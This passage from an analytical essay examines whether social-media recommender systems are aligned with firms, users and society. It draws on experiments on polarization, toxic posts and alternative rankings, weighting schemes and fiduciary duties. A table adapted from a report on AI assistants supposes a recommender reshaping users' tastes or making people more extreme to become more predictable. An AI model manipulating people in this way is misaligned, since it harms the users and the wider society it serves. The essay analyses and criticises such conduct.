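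*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, reports why people keep using an app that they would like everyone to leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users. Students might also have said they would pay because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter less. The average user placed a positive value on the map app's existence.

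Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. No mass deactivation took place because no university reached the required two-thirds participation, though participants in the Instagram and maps surveys had put the chance of one at about 45%. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. The measures also give different results. Of the TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone on campus to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. The size of the trap is therefore uncertain, but by either measure at least 33% of the participating users of each app wanted it gone.

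### From users to everybody else

The students who did not use TikTok wanted it gone more than its users did, and 83% of these non-users would pay for that. TikTok's effects on them are externalities, because they never agreed to them and nobody compensates them.

Counting non-users raises the average amount people would pay for everyone to leave TikTok from $24 to $43, which makes the verdict on TikTok harsher. But that average depends on the share of non-users in the sample. Almost half of the TikTok sample were non-users, partly because many users declined to take part, whereas about two-thirds of the students who started the survey had used TikTok in the past month. If two-thirds of the sample had been users, the average would be about $38. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from only 25 people.

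Political effects can reach well beyond a campus. A user who comes to despise the other party may not feel any worse off, but neighbours who support that party may, whether or not they have an account. Korinek and Balwit count damage to democratic processes among the externalities of social networks, and in both versions of their story about Mark they assume that a recommender can increase polarisation. Several field experiments have tested whether real recommenders do.

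*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default ranking to a reverse-chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably. Related experiments with Meta reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Those changes did not shift attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess.

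In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feed's content more selectively, and without X's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

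After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved the flagged posts far down some people's feeds for a week, which cut the number they saw by 91% compared with a control group. For others, it added flagged posts that suited their politics, raising the number by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

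Both effects went in the expected direction and did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the improvement and 0.2 to 4.8 for the deterioration. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so we don't know whether the change lasted. This early version of the study found no significant effect on engagement. ScienceBlog reports that in the version *Science* published, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged with the posts they did see at slightly higher rates.

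Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X that tested switching between feeds in both directions. It moved some users' opinions to the right. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| | Guess and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2024 | X, 2023 |
| Change to the feed | Algorithmic to chronological | Fewer or more hostile posts | Algorithmic to chronological, and the reverse |
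| Feelings about the other party | No detectable change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | No detectable change |
| Opinions on issues | No detectable change | Not studied | More conservative after switching the algorithm on, no detectable change after switching it off |

### How null and positive results can both be right

The experiments compare different pairs of feeds, so they can get different results for the same recommender. Suppose that an average user rates the other party at 30 degrees under a platform's own ranking, 30 under a chronological feed and 32 under a ranking that demotes hostile posts. Comparing the platform's ranking with the chronological feed would show no effect, but comparing it with the ranking that demotes hostile posts would show a difference of two degrees. The first comparison tests whether the recommender is worse than no recommender, and the second tests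 whether it does avoidable harm.

A chronological feed is also a poor test of any single ingredient because it changes many things at once. Facebook users who switched to one saw fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the two changes may have offset each other. On X, political activists' posts make up 27% of the algorithmic feed and 22% of the chronological one, while the shares for news organisations are 11% and 27%. Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings about the parties in one week when they removed nearly all of the most hostile posts, which suggests that such feelings are not too stable to shift in seven weeks. Switching between X's two feeds probably failed to shift them in that time because it changes the number of such posts much less.

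Gauthier and colleagues found effects of switching feeds among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed but not among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic one. The second group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. The researchers suggest that people on Facebook and Instagram, like those on X, kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to before the experiment. If so, the 2020 experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm off but not the effects it had already had. This would also explain why people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, since they stopped seeing posts from those accounts too. However, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to political posts, and Facebook in 2020 was a different platform from X under Elon Musk.

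All these experiments could also miss part of the externality. They changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people on X, and of a sample of users on Meta's platforms, while the people who write posts carried on as before. If a ranking encourages politicians to attack one another, as one Polish party's staff said Facebook's did, the treatment and control groups both see the harsher posts, so comparing the groups won't reveal that effect. Changing the ranking for everybody might have larger effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expect this of the alternative rankings they tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A null result for individuals is therefore good evidence that switching one person's feed won't change her politics, but weak evidence that the recommender has no effect on a country's politics.

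### What society wants when its members disagree

Even when an effect is well measured, someone must decide whether it is bad before judging the recommender by it. Less hostility between parties may appeal to most people on both sides. But some people would consider a shift to the right on immigration or the investigations into Donald Trump a harm, while others would consider it an improvement.

The two effects count differently under Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking, which covers only what society generally agrees on. If nearly everyone would prefer the less hostile feed, knowing its drawbacks, X's usual ordering of posts fails by that standard. None of the experiments shows such agreement, and it could be hard to reach because some people oppose bipartisanship on principle. That opposition was one of the eight attitudes that counted against a post.

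People seem unlikely to reach such agreement about the shift to the right, so the partial ranking can't be used to decide whether it counts for or against X. Korinek and Balwit distinguish between two reasons a ranking may leave outcomes unranked. People may disagree about the best outcome but agree that the operator should be free to choose, as they do about most product designs. Or they may not agree even on that, and then any choice the operator makes will be contentious until a law or a new norm settles the matter. People who think of X as a newspaper will probably put its political slant in the first category, and those who think of it as a public utility will put it in the second. Where people do agree, societies often record the agreement as rights, which rule out a few things and leave the rest open.

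The verdict also depends on how much agreement counts as general. Korinek and Balwit would relax the requirement from universal to near-universal agreement, but they don't give a figure. In the student experiment, about 71% of participants, counting both users and non-users, would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, and about 47% would pay for everyone to leave Instagram. TikTok therefore counts as worse than its absence if general agreement means two-thirds, but not if it means 90%. Instagram doesn't count as worse than its absence under either threshold.

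Lowering the threshold settles more comparisons, but below a certain point the group's preferences can again form a circle, as they did when the users, creators and operator had to choose between three feeds. With three feeds, any threshold above two-thirds prevents this. In a circle, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Anyone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these preferences, so the three levels of support add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed two-thirds.

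Adding up what people would pay doesn't require them to agree. Instagram fails by this method too, because the students who wanted it gone would pay more in total to remove it than the others would need as compensation for losing it, even though slightly more than half of all the students valued its existence. This method is close to a utilitarian social welfare function, but it measures welfare in money, so it gives more weight to people who can easily spare $50.

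Society can also mean groups of different sizes. Korinek and Balwit describe spheres of social alignment, from a club or university to a country or the whole world. A university's students might agree to keep a trending feed off their campus even if the country never would. But a smaller group leaves out more of the people affected. Americans who switched to X's algorithmic feed came to think less of Ukraine's president, and Ukrainians had no say in this. If opinions like these influenced how much aid the United States sent, a ranking that Americans were content to leave to X could still be misaligned in a sphere that included Ukraine.

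## When the verdicts conflict and when they agree

To compare verdicts by the standards of the firm, its users and society, we need to apply all three standards in the same way. One way is to ask how much better each party could have done:

shortfall for a party = its score under the best available ranking for it − its score under this ranking

A ranking is aligned with a party if the shortfall is within some tolerance, such as 10% of the party's best score.

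Suppose a platform can choose among four rankings. An engagement ranking promotes posts that users are likely to act on, a stated-preference ranking promotes posts they say they want, and a bridging ranking promotes posts that people on opposing political sides both value. The fourth is an engagement ranking with badly tuned weights. The scores below are invented, and the percentages in brackets are shortfalls.

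| Ranking | Firm | Users | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 100 (0%) | 60 (33%) | 40 (53%) |
| Stated-preference | 97 (3%) | 90 (0%) | 55 (35%) |
| Bridging | 92 (8%) | 75 (17%) | 85 (0%) |
| Badly tuned | 85 (15%) | 55 (39%) | 35 (59%) |

With zero tolerance, the engagement ranking is aligned only with the firm, the stated-preference ranking only with users, and the bridging ranking only with society. With a 10% tolerance, the stated-preference and bridging rankings are also aligned with the firm, the engagement ranking is still aligned only with the firm, and the badly tuned ranking is aligned with nobody. At 17%, the bridging ranking is aligned with everyone. So whether the parties' verdicts conflict depends partly on how much each party is expected to give up.

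The verdicts also depend on which rankings are available. If nobody had thought of the stated-preference and bridging rankings, the engagement ranking would be the best available for all three parties, and so aligned with all of them. If an engineer found a ranking that scored 98, 88 and 80, it would pass for everyone at 10%. So a conflict between the known rankings may only mean that nobody has found a better one.

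Percentages are also informative only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Suppose the firm's scores are revenue and it has fixed costs of 80. Its profits are then 20, 17, 12 and 5. The shortfall rises from 3% to 15% under the stated-preference ranking and from 8% to 40% under the bridging ranking. An executive who looks at profit would call both rankings misaligned, while one who looks at revenue would accept them.

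### Rankings that are worse for everyone

Nobody has a reason to defend the badly tuned ranking, because switching to the engagement ranking would raise the firm's score from 85 to 100, users' from 55 to 60 and society's from 35 to 40. Economists say that one option Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one party and worse for none. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto frontier. The engagement, stated-preference and bridging rankings are all on the frontier, because switching from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off.

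Pareto dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so the badly tuned ranking is dominated at any tolerance, whether the firm counts revenue or profit. The parties can agree to drop it without deciding whose goals come first, though they would still disagree about what to replace it with. A generous tolerance can hide the dominance. At 15%, the badly tuned ranking counts as aligned with the firm, even though the firm would do better with any of the other three.

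One ranking dominates another less often when more parties are counted. When YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks in 2012, the change probably helped both viewers and YouTube, since neither wanted misleading thumbnails. But it hurt the creators who made those thumbnails, so if they count as a party, the new ranking didn't dominate the old one.

### A small loss for the firm and a large gain for users

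In the invented table, the firm gives up 3 points to raise users' score by 30. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a model in which users' gain can be even larger relative to the firm's loss.

On each visit, a platform recommends two items, and the user takes one of them or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, so that their average value is zero. If 1% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. The value of taking neither item is also zero on average, and all these values vary randomly from visit to visit. If the two items have typical values a and b, then

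probability that the user takes something = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

This is 84% for two popular items. For one popular and one niche item, it is 76% unless the user is a fan. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform designed only to maximize engagement should never show anyone a niche item.

The alternative is to start by showing each user one niche item and one popular item. A fan will almost always take the niche item, so the first time a user doesn't, the platform shows that user only popular items from then on. Users who aren't fans see a niche item on about 1.1 visits on average, while fans keep getting them.

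The table compares this policy with showing only popular items. A discount factor of 0 means the platform considers only the current visit, while 0.999 means it looks roughly 1,000 visits ahead.

| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in average user utility | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

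The test lowers engagement only once or twice per user, so the loss shrinks as the platform looks further ahead. The gain in utility grows because fans benefit on every later visit, while other users soon get popular items again. With a 10% tolerance, the mixed policy narrowly fails the firm's standard at a discount factor of 0 and easily meets it at 0.9. Showing only popular items fails the users' standard at every discount factor in the table, with a shortfall of at least 23% at 0 and 35% at 0.999.

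But the fans get the whole gain. By the model's formulas, other users' utility falls by about 24% on a visit when one of the two items is niche. The policy raises users' average utility by 29% but serves almost all of them slightly worse, so a majority would vote against it if they considered only the present visit. At 0.999 the majority's loss is tiny, and few people would object.

The users in this model are also never impulsive and always choose the option worth most to them at the time. Engagement is misleading only because the platform can't tell a fan's click from anyone else's. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences for future work, so their result doesn't measure what a firm would lose by making its videos easier to stop watching. That loss could be much more than 0.011%.

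### What happens when firms wait for the results

Besbes and colleagues' result implies that a firm's patience matters, but firms usually test changes over short periods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that platforms care most about long-term results but typically run experiments that last between three days and three months.

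Deciding from short-term results usually does little harm. When Netflix reviewed 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. The participants thought effects rarely change direction, but they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and several firms have seen effects reverse after such changes.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
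| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |

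A firm that stopped these tests early would have chosen the version that later produced less activity. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* similarly reports that participants in an earlier industry workshop generally believed that many quality measures significantly improve long-term retention, even though higher-quality content often has lower predicted engagement.

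These firms did better than the platform in Besbes and colleagues' model, which always loses a little engagement by serving users well. This may be because real users can leave, while users in the model keep visiting however poor the recommendations are. If better posts keep enough users from leaving, the conflict disappears. In the invented table, if the firm waits long enough to see the stated-preference ranking is worth 101 to it, not 97, all three parties should prefer that ranking to the engagement ranking.

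We shouldn't assume that patience usually has this effect. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that published work exaggerates how often results reverse, because reversals make interesting papers. More activity also doesn't prove that users are better off. But the quality terms that mattered most in Facebook's test were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements, and probably few users missed out by not seeing these.

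### A conflict over toxic posts

Hiding toxic posts seems to cost firms more. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as rude or disrespectful. It hid 7% of what the group would have seen over six weeks.

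These users spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. With a 10% tolerance, the change is aligned with Facebook if measured by time but misaligned if measured by advertisements. On Twitter, users saw 6% fewer advertisements. They spent 22% more time on other websites, mainly other social media, so rivals probably gained some of what the firms lost.

Other people benefited, because these users' posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. It is less clear whether the users themselves benefited. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but not to read profane ones, which they found more entertaining. The user's interests may therefore conflict with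 the firm's when posts are hateful, but not when they are profane.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement. Their six-week study may be too short to be sure of this, since watch time on YouTube took up to three months to recover after the platform demoted tabloid-style videos.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

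The best evidence on how all three parties fare under the same rankings comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Stray and colleagues held a competition for rankings that might improve relations between people, picked three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two rankings of their own. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension installed for at least a week, each randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or a control group.

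"Uprank Bridging" promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also demoted insults, scapegoating and moral outrage. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. "Diverse Approval" replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable and engaging. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics.

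The table shows the effects compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
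| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **−0.37*** | **+0.32*** | **−0.20*** |

The polarization index measures how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. On a 100-degree scale, the average gap in warmth was about 40 degrees, and the rankings narrowed it by 1.5. At its recent pace, the gap grows by that much in roughly two and a half years, though the estimate for warmth alone is distinguishable from zero only at the looser 10% level. On X alone, Piccardi and colleagues had shifted feelings towards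 the other party by about two degrees. The rankings also made people slightly more trusting of others in general. They did not detectably change people's well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even though Add News was designed to improve news knowledge.

Society gained a little, but users reported slightly worse experiences. The experience index combines four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. The two indexes measure different things, so we can't compare the users' loss of 0.038 with society's gain of 0.027. In the last question, users are also judging something other than their own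 interests, so someone who sees more news might answer yes more often without enjoying the feed any less.

The conflict between users and society may also be avoidable. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without a detectable decline in users' experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the post that announced the results, suggests two explanations for the decline under Add News: the team never had a proper round of user testing, or news about the other party is depressing even when it reduces hostility.

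### Did the firms lose?

Despite that post's title, engagement fell on two of the three platforms, as Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible*. Users spent about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. With a 10% tolerance, the new rankings would pass for Facebook and narrowly fail for Reddit, but the estimates are too imprecise to be confident that the two results differ. Total time across the platforms fell by about 2%, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

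Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization and increased time on X by about 16%, with no detectable harm to users' experience. If more time is good for X, its own ranking may be Pareto-dominated. Stray and colleagues conclude only that "we cannot assume that every platform is on the Pareto frontier" of what is good for business and for society.

This caution is justified. The extension changed all three feeds at once, and the surveys did not measure polarization separately for each platform, so the reduction may have come from Facebook or Reddit. The experience index also combines the three platforms, and there may have been a loss too small to detect.

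The increase in time spent on X is also less general than the bottom row of the table suggests. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, and the average of the five rankings' separate effects is only 0.13 minutes. The published effect for all five rankings together is 0.32 minutes, but this may mainly describe the two Uprank Bridging rankings. On each platform, the published effect on time for all five is within 0.001 minutes of the effect for those two combined.

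Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief. This could explain why people spent more time on X when the extension demoted outrage, but it fits less well with the result for Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones that should have appealed to both sides.

Time spent on a platform is also an uncertain measure of a ranking's value to the firm. The extension left advertisements where they were in the feed, and Stray and colleagues did not report how many advertisements people saw or how much revenue these earned. In the experiment on toxic posts, the number of advertisements that people saw on Facebook fell three times as much as the time they spent there. An operator may also have other aims, and its executives, staff and shareholders may disagree about them.

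The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Some participants may have moved to their phones when their desktop feeds changed, which would look like a loss of engagement. Their phones also kept showing the ordinary feeds, which probably weakened the effect on polarization. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though people in the treatment groups were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group.

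MySky, a newer feed for the social network Bluesky that builds on the Challenge, has sliders that let users set how much predicted engagement and constructiveness count in the ranking. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Sliders could reduce the shortfall for users who know what they want. They do less for society, because someone who becomes more hostile after choosing the most engaging feed also harms people who did not make that choice.

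## Whose goals should count

A shortfall measures how much a party loses under a ranking, but not whether the loss is acceptable. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray and colleagues, 2021) aims to align recommendations with users, system designers and society together. Usually no single ranking is best for all three, and the paper's methods are better at finding out what people value than at deciding whose values should take priority.

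### How firms build values into a ranking

Stray and colleagues found a common pattern in how large platforms had changed their recommenders to promote values such as diversity, well-being and accuracy. Staff identify a kind of content that people should see more or less of and collect examples, which paid workers or users label. Staff then train a model on the labels and use its predictions to adjust the ranking.

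One of their cases is clickbait, the misleading headlines that do well when a recommender ranks by clicks. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook first measured how long a reader spent on a page before coming back, since people soon leave a disappointing article. Simple measures like this miss a lot, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained models on examples people had labelled as clickbait. Recommenders with these models did better than those that relied on hand-made measures alone.

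An operator can make a model's prediction part of what the recommender learns to optimise, or launch only changes that reduce clickbait overall. It can also move individual posts up or down as it builds each feed. In the invented feed from earlier, the stranger's angry post scored 0.56 and the friend's photo 0.40. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that the angry post is hostile, and the operator subtracts 0.3 times that chance from the score. The post drops to 0.38 and the photo goes first. If the operator subtracts only 0.2 times the chance, the post scores 0.44 and stays ahead.

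The order therefore depends both on the people who labelled the examples, who decided what counts as hostile, and on the operator, who decided how much hostility matters. Either may disagree with the user. To identify false news, Facebook has used both professional fact-checkers and users who flag posts, and the two may well disagree.

Stray and colleagues mainly object that this way of working is reactive. Firms deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and the solution can cause another. Ranking by time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Staff are also most likely to notice problems that affect them and their friends, so their moral views count for more than other people's. The firm has in effect chosen a standard, even if nobody there did so deliberately.

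### Asking more people

The paper proposes four directions for research: better measures of alignment, participatory design, interactive value learning, and reliance on informed judgements.

Governments already track well-being by asking people how they feel and what they have done, and by collecting statistics such as the unemployment rate. An operator could test a new ranking against similar measures.

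Interactive value learning would let people correct a recommender as they use it. According to Stray and colleagues, search engines and online shops cause fewer problems because their users express more clearly what they want. The recommenders with the most troubling side effects often have endless feeds or autoplay, which require almost no input from the user. Stray and colleagues suggest building on methods such as Inverse Reward Design, which treats an engineer's written objective as a clue to what she wanted and allows that the objective may be wrong in situations she did not foresee.

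To get an informed judgement, an operator could show a user a summary of what she watched over the past month, give her time to think about it, and ask how well it matched her goals. Our Instagram user might watch strangers' videos every night and still say that they matched her goals poorly.

These three directions could all help an operator learn more about what a person wants, but they don't resolve conflicts between people. Participatory design comes closer to doing so. In one project, volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food charity each helped build a model of their own preferences about who should receive a delivery. The project then used these models to vote on their behalf. Participants thought the resulting system was fair, and it distributed food better than before.

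The charity counted the votes with a Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Under this rule, the three feeds that users, creators and the operator ranked in a circle earlier tie with 3 points each. Friends' posts win with 5 points if the users' ballot counts twice, and the longest-watched feed wins with 5 if the operator's does. The parties can vote for what they want, but somebody still has to decide how many votes each party gets. It probably helped that everyone at the charity wanted to get food to people who needed it, whereas users, creators and Meta have less in common.

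A broader group, Stray, Halevy, Assar and colleagues, took up the subject in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis that draws on economics, psychology, ethics and law as well as computer science. It collects the values most relevant to recommenders and considers them from the perspectives of industry practice, measurement, product design and public policy. Its aim differs slightly from that of the 2021 paper, which includes system designers among those whose goals should count. The synthesis is about how recommenders can enact the values of the individuals and societies they serve. This aim leaves out the operator, which still runs the recommender. The synthesis also lists resolving trade-offs between stakeholders as an open problem, so adding policy to the available tools did not settle whose goals come first.

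### Choosing the weights

Engineers who have several objectives usually add them up, as X does with its fifteen predicted actions. An operator could do the same with parties:

total = (firm's weight × firm's score) + (users' weight × users' score) + (society's weight × society's score)

The table applies three sets of weights to the invented rankings from the previous section. The engagement ranking scored 100 for the firm, 60 for users and 40 for society; the stated-preference ranking scored 97, 90 and 55; and the bridging ranking scored 92, 75 and 85.

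| Weights (firm, users, society) | Engagement | Stated-preference | Bridging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, 3%, 2% | **97.6** | 96.0 | 91.4 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 82.0 | **90.7** | 86.2 |
| One third each | 66.7 | 80.7 | **84.0** |

Each ranking wins under some set of weights. Someone who thinks only the firm's goals matter can give the other parties a weight of zero, and someone who wants to count only users can do the same. The formula therefore restates the original disagreement as one about percentages without resolving it. It does show how extreme the weights must be for the engagement ranking to win. The firm needs at least about 85% of the total weight, and over 90% if the rest goes entirely to users.

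The result depends on the units as well as the weights. The firm's scores run from 85, under the badly tuned ranking, to 100, while society's run from 35 to 85. If an engineer rescales each party's scores so that its worst ranking gets 0 and its best gets 100, and keeps each party's weight at a third, the stated-preference ranking scores 73 and the bridging ranking 68. This reverses their order, although nobody's opinion of any ranking has changed. The order reverses because rescaling makes each of the firm's original points count for more relative to society's. If an operator says only that its weights are equal, readers don't have enough information to interpret the result, because they also need to know the scales.

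Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking compares outcomes only where people generally agree. It therefore doesn't have to weigh different people's goals against each other, but it leaves many choices open.

### Who belongs on the list

Assigning weights also requires deciding which parties to include, and researchers choose different ones. In multistakeholder recommendation, a field that Robin Burke helped to establish, the usual parties are the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the system's operator. *Beyond Personalization*, by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius, Burke and colleagues (2019), sets out a research programme for judging recommenders by what they do for each party.

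Providers, such as musicians and shopkeepers, are easy to overlook in a list of users, designers and society. On some services, the recommender must consider them because a recommendation works only if both sides accept it. Suppose a dating app can show a woman one of two men. There is an 80% chance that she would accept the first man but a 10% chance that he would accept her, so the chance of a match is 8%. With the second man, each has a 40% chance of accepting the other, so the chance of a match is 16%. A recommender that considered only her preferences would choose the first man and serve her worse. The case for considering providers is less clear on Instagram, because a viewer can enjoy a video even if its creator gets nothing from the view. But creators who get too little may leave, as musicians might leave Spotify.

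The Google DeepMind report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) covers software agents that act on a user's instructions. It considers four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at the expense of another, and the report describes six ways this could happen. The third column of the table applies these to recommenders.

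| Favours | At the expense of | Possible example in a feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | User | Autoplay keeps her watching after she has had enough |
| Developer | Society | Hostile posts raise engagement and make party supporters colder towards each other |
| User | Society | Someone chooses the angriest feed and becomes hostile to her neighbours |
| Society | User | The feed adds news she doesn't enjoy, to reduce polarisation |
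| AI system | User | The recommender changes her tastes to make her more predictable |
| AI system | Society | The recommender makes many people more extreme for the same reason |

This framework improves on a two-way contrast between the firm and everyone else because it also treats a feed as misaligned if it serves society by making users miserable. Serving the public good therefore isn't automatically a defence. Add News, one of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, may have produced a mild version of such a feed.

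The last two rows fit recommenders poorly because a ranking model like X's only makes predictions, whereas an advanced assistant might have goals of its own. If a recommender changes people's tastes because its operator trained it to get clicks, the operator benefits, and the case belongs in the first or second row. None of the six kinds describes a system that favours users or society at the developer's expense, perhaps because a developer that loses too much can withdraw the product.

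It is hard to decide how much is "too much". A feed with advertisements favours the operator somewhat at the user's expense, but the user gets the service free. Under Gabriel and colleagues' test, the question is whether that exchange is justified. This seems more useful than asking whether the operator gains at all, but people will still answer it differently. Societies often deal with such disagreements by giving one party a legal duty to another.

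### Can a platform be loyal to its users?

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put a patient's or client's interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argues that online firms such as Facebook should owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He reasons that users, like patients, hand over sensitive information, depend on the firm's expertise and can't easily check what it does.

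Balkin's version is less demanding than a doctor's duty. A social network could still sell advertisements and make money from data, but it could not win people's trust and then use their information against them. It would presumably break the duty if it used a teenager's history to find when she feels worst about her body and showed her diet advertisements then. It is harder to say whether a feed that keeps her up until 2 a.m. would break it, because she may enjoy every video.

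In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that such firms' directors already have fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, as Facebook's did under the law of Delaware, where it was incorporated. Because Facebook sells its users' attention, directors who also owed loyalty to users would have to serve two groups whose interests conflict. A doctor would be in the same position if nearly all her income came from waiting-room advertisements and she earned more the longer patients stayed there. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make the firms look respectable and distract lawmakers from changing the firms' business model or market power.

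Balkin answers that duties to stockholders have always been subject to other laws. A company can't dump poison in a river just because it is profitable, and directors who obey the law have not betrayed their investors. This is convincing as a matter of law. If a statute required Facebook to put users first, its directors could comply without betraying their investors.

The objection is stronger on incentives. A ban on notifications at night is easy to obey and check, but a general duty of loyalty would apply to every change in the ranking, and the staff who decide on those changes may earn bonuses for engagement. How much this matters depends on the size of the conflict. In the invented table, the firm loses only 3 points out of 100 by using the ranking that users prefer, and a duty of loyalty might outweigh that. If it lost 40, staff would have a strong reason to look for ways around the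 duty.

*AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to software instead of boards of directors. An AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent and prioritises users' interests. A firm can therefore make its system more loyal without abolishing advertising. For example, Instagram could explain why it ranked a video first, and let a user order her feed by what she says she wants. Aguirre and colleagues discuss ways to encourage loyalty, ranging from competition (since people may prefer loyal products) to strict regulation.

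Disclosure alone would probably achieve little. Our Instagram user may already know that Meta earns more when she keeps watching, and knowing this does not make the next video easier to resist.

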